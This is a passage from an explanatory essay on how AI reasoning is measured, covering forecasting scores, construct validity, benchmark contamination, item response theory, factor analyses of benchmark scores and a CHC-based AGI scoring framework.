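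| The train will be late | 0.6 | It was on time | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The shop will be closed | 0.1 | It was open | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, because of the 30% chance that the forecast would be completely wrong.

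The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling cases apart, which calibration alone doesn't require. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, one forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain every day. Another might give 90% on 50 days, 45 of them rainy, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of them rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster scores 0.09 and the first 0.21, where lower is better.

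Game results don't show directly whether a player's estimates were good, because a model could win with poor estimates if its opponents' were worse. *Confident at the moment of action* points out that Game Arena measures only outcomes, such as wins, chips and votes. It tests what language models believe while they play a game with hidden information, and finds those beliefs miscalibrated.

Forecasting real events is a cleaner test of judgement, because the answers don't exist yet and can't be in any model's training data. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, compared language models with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting contests. After adjusting for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The leading models already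 outperformed ordinary members of the public. The institute estimated that, if progress continued at the same rate, models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year.

GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models of December 2026 can do. It does show that the best human forecasters were only slightly ahead more than a year ago, when the best language models were still losing chess games to amateurs.

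## When a test score shows that a system has the trait

Chess ratings, puzzle scores and forecasting scores measure how well a system did on particular tasks. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the system can reason. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the test's *construct validity*, which is how well it measures the trait its makers say it measures.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for tests that nobody can check directly. An employer can check a typing test by comparing the scores with how fast people later type at work. A psychologist with an anxiety test has no such direct measure, and has to work out what a theory of anxiety predicts and see whether the scores fit. In one of the paper's examples, the scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have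 failed an exam. Anxiety could explain this, but so could ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also match other students' ratings of who is tense and have almost no connection with career aims.

A test can become more trustworthy than the evidence that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and thermometer readings roughly agreed with those judgments. But thermometers also gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, which touch could not do, so people came to trust thermometers more than touch.

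Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. Suppose the scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which the testers' definition of creativity excludes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the scores reflects something other than creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, probably about 36% or more of the variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

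According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists do this validation work, so nobody knows how valid many popular tests are. Højer and colleagues write that AI research has no solid method yet for building valid tests of constructs as complex and loosely defined as reasoning.

### The argument from a score to a trait

Someone who concludes from a high score that a system has a trait is relying on an argument like this:

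1. The questions are a fair sample of the situations that call for the trait.
2. Nothing except the trait would have produced so many right answers.
3. Systems that score highly on the test also do well in other situations that call for the trait.
4. This system scored highly.
5. So this system probably has the trait.

The claim about other situations is the most useful to check because evidence for it also supports the two claims before it. If high scorers keep succeeding at new tasks, the questions were probably a reasonable sample and the right answers probably did not come from a trick.

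The questions in a test are often an unfair sample of the problems it is meant to cover. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a model's score on such questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

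Tests with the same label can also measure very different things. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compared one small DeepSeek model's scores on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Score | What the questions require |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Simple reasoning about school word problems |
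| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Harder mathematical reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | The hardest mathematical reasoning of the four |

A reader might conclude from the first score alone that the model reasons well, or from the last alone that it hardly reasons at all. The GPQA score is hard to interpret even by itself, because a system that knew no chemistry would do badly on it however well it reasoned.

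### How benchmark designers define and sample what they measure

Bean and colleagues carried out the broadest check on these practices. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Using a keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers, they narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers and what its designers concluded.

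| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Reasoning was a common subject, accounting for 18.5% of benchmarks. The reviewers found weaknesses in almost every paper. They judged 47.8% of the definitions they found to be contested, and about one benchmark in eight took its questions solely from data that was easy to get (convenience sampling).

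Without statistics, readers can't tell whether a small gap between two scores is due to chance. If one model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 152, the first scores 4 percentage points higher, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

Bean and colleagues work through GSM8K as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its designers also present it as a way to probe reasoning, and say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues want to know how much each contributes, and how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general.

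The review's exact percentages depend somewhat on who coded the papers. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and everything since 2024.

### Right answers without the trait

Contamination is the simplest way for a model to get right answers without the trait. If a model has memorised 30 of 100 questions and can work out half of the other 70, it will score 65, but it would get only half of a new set right. In the most extreme measured case, a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, although it cannot learn a game.

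The evidence for language models is usually less direct. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, which suggests that the models had seen the originals. GPT-4o got 98.3% on questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Zhou and colleagues attribute such high scores to contamination because the questions are so typical of published material. This argument is weaker, since easy questions would also lead to high scores.

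Bean and colleagues recommend that designers withhold some questions and put a *canary string*, a unique piece of random text, in the files they publish. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. Burnell and colleagues go further and want the questions to stay private, with an independent body checking both the questions and the results. But a canary string doesn't help if someone copies the questions to a website without it, and private questions are harder for outsiders to check for mistakes, such as the unsolvable river crossings in Apple's puzzle study. A program that generates new questions for every test avoids both problems, but a model may still learn patterns in the generated questions.

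Questions can also contain clues that lead to the answer in a way the designers didn't intend. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem in a data-interpretation test for people, where scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. The language model o3 got slightly more of the ConceptARC grids right than people did, although it stated the intended rule less often. Guessing is a cruder shortcut on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options will score about 55.

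Developers can also train a model for a test without using any of its questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a benchmark turns performance into an explicit target for optimisation. Bean and colleagues add that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If many teams keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, they will end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular. The early version of o3 that did well on the first ARC-AGI puzzles had trained on the public examples, and a few months later o3 solved almost none of the second version. But the second version is harder for people too, so the training explains at most part of the gap.

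Practice for a test can also produce a real ability. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a way to check whether it has from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the higher score is genuine, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. The same check would work for a model that had practised on a million puzzles. For example, researchers could test whether it had also become better at planning delivery routes.

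Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers on evaluating AI systems, of which 83% covered technical performance and only 30% included any evaluation centred on users. When researchers do compare different tasks, a system's results can differ surprisingly, as when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well on ARC-AGI-2's grids and badly on ARC-AGI-3's games.

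### When a low score hides an ability

People make the opposite mistake when they take a failure as proof that a system lacks the trait. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test on which many students misread the questions. Those students' low scores are weak evidence that they are bad at mathematics.

Language models can fail a test for many reasons other than lacking the trait. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when the setup stopped discarding its earlier reasoning. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which is itself difficult for some models. They suggest testing the format separately and letting a model try again if it gets only the format wrong.

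Designers can also make a question harder without asking for more of the trait. In an earlier version of their study, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe bundling ten simple additions into one question that counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole question right only about 60% of the time, even though the additions are no harder.

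Another problem is how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will almost certainly fail if given one attempt, but it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Whether that one success shows an ability depends on whether the model could have succeeded by luck, which is plausible for a multiple-choice question but not for a long proof.

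A single success is good evidence that a system has an ability if nothing else could explain the success. A single failure is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability, but repeated failures under varied and favourable conditions are much stronger evidence. Anyone who still blames the prompt after repeated failures should name a prompt that would work and try it, because otherwise no result could count against their claim that the system has the ability.

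### Tests designed for people

A test that works well for people may measure something different in a machine. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) discusses this as external validity, meaning whether a test remains valid outside the group and setting it was designed for.

Human tests depend on facts about people that testers rarely need to state. Repeating ten digits backwards is hard because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and those who do it well tend to do well on other mental tests. A short computer program can reverse a million digits, but nobody would expect it to be good at anything else. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of their list of abilities partly because we learn little about AI systems from measuring them.

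One kind of evidence that a test measures the same thing in people and machines is that the same questions are hard for both. Researchers could check this by comparing the answers of people and models with equal total scores, question by question. If people solved 90% of the problems that include an irrelevant number and models solved only 40%, those problems would be measuring something different in the two groups. Psychologists use this method to look for questions that are unfair to one group of people.

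Researchers could also check whether test scores correlate with the same other abilities in people and models. If people who do well on a planning test also run projects well, but models that do well on it don't, the test isn't measuring planning in models in the sense that matters. Researchers can get a third kind of evidence by changing the questions. Adding a step to a reasoning problem should make it harder for both groups, while changing the names in it should make little difference to either. Researchers can also study how each group reaches its answers, using people's comments as they work and the activity inside a model.

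People and machines don't have to match in every respect, and they may not even need the same test. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in completely different ways, but they call both temperature because the same theory covers both. If psychologists had an equally good theory of reasoning, they could measure it with one test in people and another in machines.

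Researchers don't share a definition of reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl use aggression to show how such disagreements affect test validity. If one researcher defines aggression as open assault and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it isn't. Similarly, someone who defines reasoning by what a system accomplishes and someone who defines it by the system's internal process may never agree on which tests measure it.

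### The model alone or the whole system

A modern AI system usually combines a language model with instructions, tools such as web search, and a harness. A tester has to decide which of these to include in the test.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for testing the system as a whole. Developers often don't disclose how a system's parts work, and it may not be possible to separate them. A test of the bare model also wouldn't show how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and nobody tests those one at a time to decide whether a person is intelligent.

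They also worry that if testers attribute intelligence to the whole system, a model's intelligence will depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to remember the answer, but only the ability to search if it can look the answer up. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to the designers of each test, and ask that the people the system is compared with have the same tools.

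A calculator is easy to classify as a tool because it improves arithmetic and little else, so a varied set of tests would show one higher score and many unchanged ones. Memory is harder to classify. A person who forgot everything after a minute would fail at nearly every task, and few people would compare restoring their memory to giving them a tool. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from setups that differ mainly in how much of its own reasoning the model keeps.

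How to interpret a score depends on whether the added part performs the task being tested. The chess program Queen, for example, plays at grandmaster level only because of the separate chess network inside it. Its score is useful to someone who wants a strong opponent, but it doesn't show whether language models can play chess. Testers can help both kinds of reader by publishing scores with and without each part when the parts can be separated.

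Test designers can sometimes make a tool irrelevant. Bean and colleagues suggest that models answer GSM8K questions with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and that the scoring program calculate the result, so that having a calculator would make no difference.

### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question alike, although some are easy for nearly every system and others separate strong systems from weak ones. *Item response theory* is a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together. A common version gives the probability of a right answer as:

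P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates test takers whose abilities are close to its difficulty.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. The exponent is −1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the model's chance of answering correctly is 1 ÷ 1.22, or about 82%. If the difficulty were 1, equal to the ability, the chance would be 50%.

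*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a question with a discrimination of about 2.45. A model whose ability is half a point above the question's difficulty has a 77% chance of answering correctly, and a model half a point below has a 23% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, those chances would be 56% and 44%, so the question would barely distinguish the two models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) presents the basic idea of separating ability from difficulty using the simplest version of the theory, which gives every question the same discrimination.

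The method works less well for AI systems than for people, mainly because there are fewer AI systems to test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exam boards have large numbers of candidates, whereas AI researchers have tens or hundreds of models, which makes their estimates much less precise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) split its models into two halves and analysed each separately. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. On another benchmark, the figure was 38%. A correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

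Translation can also change a question's discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined the same mathematics problems in several languages and found that their discrimination in one language correlated only weakly with their discrimination in another, at 0.103 on average. The researchers attribute this to the wording in each language, though imprecise estimates of discrimination would also lower the correlation.

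Item response theory also can't show which ability a test measures. Its usual form assumes that results on two questions are correlated only because test takers with more of the ability do better on both. If several models had memorised the same leaked questions, they would tend to get all of those questions right. This would also make the results correlate, and the ability scores could reflect memorisation instead.

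### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

Zhou and colleagues tried to make ability scores easier to interpret. They wrote 18 scales for rating questions. Some cover abilities such as logical reasoning, some cover areas of knowledge such as natural science, and others cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and every level has a description and examples. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

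GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues selected the questions rated no higher on any other scale, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and found the level at which it would succeed half the time.

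Llama 3.1 405B had an ability level of 4.3 for natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, unlike estimates from item response theory.

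The ratings make it possible to predict results on new questions. The DeepSeek model in the comparison of four benchmarks had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 for three kinds of reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2, 1 and 0, so the model should usually succeed. Many OlymMATH Hard questions require level 4 or 5.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make such predictions from the ratings and an estimate of how easily each question can be guessed. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do this half the time. The program did so 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

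Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the predictions as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The study's figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o measures how well the program ranks questions, not the percentage of its predictions that are correct, so the summary's 88% seems to be a misreading.

The ratings also show what benchmarks test. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the abilities its designers name and to require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions, though the thresholds are a matter of judgement. MedCalcBench, which its designers present as a test of medical calculation, mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. A mixed test may be more realistic, because a doctor doing such a calculation also has to find the right details, but its score shouldn't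 count as a score for calculation alone.

The ratings can predict failures well without identifying their real causes. Ice cream sales on a beach help to predict how many swimmers will need rescuing, because hot days increase both. Similarly, questions that demand more logic may also be longer and less familiar, and a model may fail for those reasons instead. Zhou and colleagues rate length and familiarity separately, which helps to distinguish these causes. Stronger evidence would come from pairs of questions that differ in only one demand.

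The set also has few questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest models of December 2026 are much more capable than those in the study. Measuring the newer models would require harder questions and scales with higher levels.

### Whether critics keep changing the standard

When a machine passes a test that people took as a sign of intelligence, critics often decide it was not such a good sign after all. AI researchers have complained about this for decades. A well-known version is Tesler's theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The usual example is chess, which people had long treated as a mark of intelligence. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics dismissed the victory as brute-force calculation. If critics do this every time, no machine can satisfy them.

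The critics can reply, as Chollet does, that playing chess well was never good evidence of general intelligence in a machine, because a machine can play well and do nothing else. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. So a task's difficulty for people did not reliably show whether a machine would need general ability to do it.

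The critics are right about chess. Deep Blue won without the abilities that people had expected a winner to have, which showed that winning at chess doesn't prove a system has them. People's first impressions of machines can also be too generous. Højer and colleagues cite Joseph Weizenbaum's observation in the 1960s that people credit even simple chatbots with knowledge and insight. Withdrawing that credit later may only correct the mistake.

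This reply doesn't excuse every change of standard. Someone who rejects a test after a machine passes it should be able to explain how the machine could have passed without the trait, or name another task that requires the trait and show that the machine fails it. Cronbach and Meehl held that a tester can't keep claiming that a test measures a construct when the predictions repeatedly fail. The same rule should apply to a critic who repeatedly and wrongly predicts that machines will fail the next test of reasoning.

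It also helps to set the standard before the results arrive. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove that a system was an AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it refused to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI six months later. A critic who had called the games a decisive test in March and found fault with them only in September would have had to justify the change.

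## Whether the traits form one general ability, and how scores are combined

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at mental arithmetic and at completing visual patterns, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in many populations and with many kinds of test. They call it the *positive manifold* because almost all correlations between the tests are positive.

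If AI systems show the same pattern, a good score on a reasoning test is some evidence that a system can also plan and solve puzzles, and a single number might sum up its intelligence fairly well. If they don't, each trait needs its own test, and anyone who combines the scores has to decide how much a strength in one trait should make up for a weakness in another.

### From correlations to a general factor

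*Factor analysis* is a statistical method for checking whether a few hidden quantities, called factors, could account for many correlations between tests. A test's *loading* on a factor is the correlation between the test and that factor. If two tests have nothing in common except one factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on it.

Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual patterns all correlate with one another at 0.64. A single factor fits these results if every test has a loading of 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The factor then accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64%, of the variation in each test's scores. The other 36% comes from abilities specific to that test and from chance.

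The good fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because an analyst can nearly always find three loadings that match three correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings on a single factor, so that factor can fail to fit. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.64 with each other, two spatial tests do the same, and each verbal test correlates at only 0.32 with each spatial one. No single factor can reproduce all six correlations, but a verbal factor and a spatial factor can if all the loadings are 0.8 and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Psychologists often explain the correlation between the factors with a general factor one level up, called the *g* factor.

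Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. Psychologists often treat this sum, called the first component, as a measure of *g* (Murphy, 2017, *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*). In people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. These percentages aren't interchangeable with those from factor analysis, because the first component also includes some of what is specific to each test. For the three tests that correlate at 0.64, the first component accounts for 76% of the variation, compared with 64% for the factor. With 12 tests and the same correlations, the first component would account for 67%.

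### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a survey of earlier factor analyses, which built on work by Raymond Cattell. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three levels:

- the general factor, *g*, at the top;
- broad abilities in the middle, such as fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed;
- narrow abilities at the base, such as induction and associative memory.

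Crystallised intelligence, one of the broad abilities, is the knowledge and skills that people gain by learning. It correlates with fluid reasoning, but Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier. A retired accountant may be slower than her granddaughter at a new kind of puzzle but know far more words. A theory with only a general factor could not describe that difference.

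In people, deduction and induction are both part of fluid reasoning. According to Murphy's review, skill at solving complex, unfamiliar problems is also linked to fluid reasoning and correlates highly with general ability. Several researchers still consider it a distinct skill that people can improve with practice.

How much the distinction matters depends on what someone wants to know. Studies of job performance found for decades that tests of specific abilities added little once researchers knew a person's general ability. Murphy thinks this led psychologists to stop looking too early. It is hard to find a better predictor of performance in almost any job than general ability, but general ability explains little because most measures of it mix fluid and crystallised intelligence. One applicant might reach a given total by knowing a great deal and another by working things out quickly, and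 that difference would matter to an employer whose machines change every year.

### Rival explanations of the general factor

Spearman believed *g* is a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly on a wide range of tasks. Louis Thurstone, another early psychologist, thought *g* only summarises several narrower abilities. A cost-of-living index is a summary in this sense, because it rises when most prices rise but does not cause them to rise.

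Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that *g* is at least a consistent measure. Sets of tests that psychologists designed independently produce general factors that correlate above 0.95. This doesn't show that *g* is a general ability, because a good summary of test scores would also be consistent, and a general factor can appear in several ways without a general ability.

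Godfrey Thomson proposed one of them in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses a random 64 of them. Any two tests will share about 41, and if every process matters equally, the tests will correlate at about 41 ÷ 64, or 0.64, as in the three-test example. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 would fit these correlations perfectly, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to the factor. In a related theory from 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed that tests draw on overlapping processes, and that the processes controlling attention are involved in so many tests that a weakness in them lowers scores on almost every test.

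Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that improving one ability helps improve others. A child with a good memory learns more words, which makes it easier to follow explanations in arithmetic, and practicing arithmetic may improve her memory for numbers. Abilities that started out unrelated would become correlated over the years.

Correlations measured at one time can't show which account is right, because all the accounts predict a positive manifold. Experiments would help. For example, if abilities support one another's growth, training one should eventually improve others. Researchers could test this more easily with AI models than with children, by training two copies of a model on the same material and giving one extra practice at a single skill.

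### Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Actual scores look much more as if a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common than as if each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. Many leaderboards assume the second extreme, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as naive.

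In an early study from 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they tried to divide the benchmarks among CHC abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor and a factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores measured "achievement" better than intelligence, because they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

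A smaller study in 2023 found a separate reasoning factor, alongside factors for comprehension and language modelling. Reasoning correlated with comprehension at 0.51. But the study tested only 29 models and its statistical fit was poor, so it's weak evidence that reasoning is distinct.

Newer studies have also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though up to three factors were stronger than random data would produce. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. That is far above the human figure, but the percentage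 would be lower with more benchmarks and the same correlations.

The same pattern appears in tests of other abilities, such as creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one component accounted for 81.5% of the variation. It also reports that the pattern survived a check on whether this "creativity factor" was just general capability. The check matters because an analysis of creativity tests alone will find a creativity factor even if the same quantity also drives scores in mathematics.

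### Size, release date and shared training data

Critics suspect that benchmark scores correlate because models differ in size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so any sample that mixes large and small models will show a general factor. Age similarly explains why primary school children with bigger feet know more words, and that correlation would almost disappear in a class where everyone was exactly eight.

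Kearns tested this on 19 sets of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, using a large collection of models whose sizes are public. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. When the factor analysis included size, it produced two large factors instead of a single dominant one. This version did better on measures that reward simplicity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. So size accounts for some of the general factor, but much of it remains unexplained. Some of the rest may still reflect scale, since models of equal size can differ greatly in how much text they learned from.

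Release date causes a similar problem, because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rise over time, then looked only at whether each model was above or below the trend for its date. The general component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%.

He also compared models released close together. The component accounted for 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise, but seven models is a small sample, and the fall could have another cause. As scores on an older benchmark bunch near the top, chance has more influence on the order of the models, and correlations with other benchmarks weaken.

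Krakauer's case that models trade one ability for another is less convincing. After he removed the general component, the average correlation between the five benchmarks was −0.24. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general component, the remainders of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. This makes the average correlation near −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, at 0.59, and so did school word problems and coding, at 0.53. This suggests that models, like people, have some narrower groups of abilities below the general factor.

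The effect of shared training data is harder to remove from the figures. Most language models learn from much of the same internet text, and many are modified copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded most of them, partly for this reason. Developers also try to raise their models' scores on the same well-known benchmarks. If every company improves its training data for mathematics and coding at the same time, the two scores will rise together even if the skills are unrelated.

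The general factor is still useful. It can reflect real differences in ability, since an older child knows more words and more arithmetic than a younger one, and a larger model may be better at both. Someone choosing between two models can use a good mathematics score to predict a good coding score without knowing why the two are correlated. But the factor is weak evidence that models have a single faculty for reasoning, planning and puzzle solving.

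It also covers only what the benchmarks cover, and these studies include few tests of strategy. Strategy may be partly separate from general ability, since models' rankings on *GENSTRAT*'s invented card games predicted their results in other games better than general capability did.

### The uneven profile

Tests can show a strong general factor even when each system's abilities are at very different levels. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 2, 3 and 4 on remembering last week's conversations, while a typical person scores 50 on both. The models' two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is far above the typical person in mathematics and far below in memory. If all three scored 0 for memory, there would be no variation to analyse, and memory would be missing from the results.

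One explanation for profiles of this kind comes from *Moravec's paradox*, Hans Moravec's observation that machines match adults at checkers more easily than they match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how. Abstract thought, which he estimated may be less than 100,000 years old, is hard for people because evolution has barely begun to refine it. Engineers should therefore expect the old, effortless abilities to be the hardest to copy.

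The explanation fits some weaknesses of language models. Remembering new experiences for a long time is an ancient ability, which squirrels need to find their nuts, and it has been one of the hardest for models to acquire. The explanation fits less well with models' ability to transcribe speech and recognise everyday objects in photographs, which people also do without effort. The supply of training data explains these cases better, since the internet contains enormous numbers of captioned pictures and transcribed recordings, but very few records of what it is like to keep one's balance.

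The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, and thinks it mainly describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on. He has a point, because people rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both. If people collect only the surprising cases, they will find a paradox whether or not it matters how long ago an ability evolved.

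### A score built from CHC theory

The best-known attempt to measure the whole profile is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The framework has ten components, based mainly on the broad abilities in CHC theory, and one of the co-authors, Kevin McGrew, is a leading CHC theorist. Each component is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

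| Component | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
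| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently and without invention | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The reasoning component has five parts, each with its own standard for passing.

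| Part | Worth | Standard | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2% | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2% |
| Induction | 4% | Matrix puzzles, in words and in pictures | 2% |
| Theory of mind | 2% | Human-level scores on two tests about what people know and believe | 2% |
| Planning | 1% | 90% on two tests, one on schedules such as trips and one on stacking blocks | 1% |
| Adaptation | 1% | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test | 0% |

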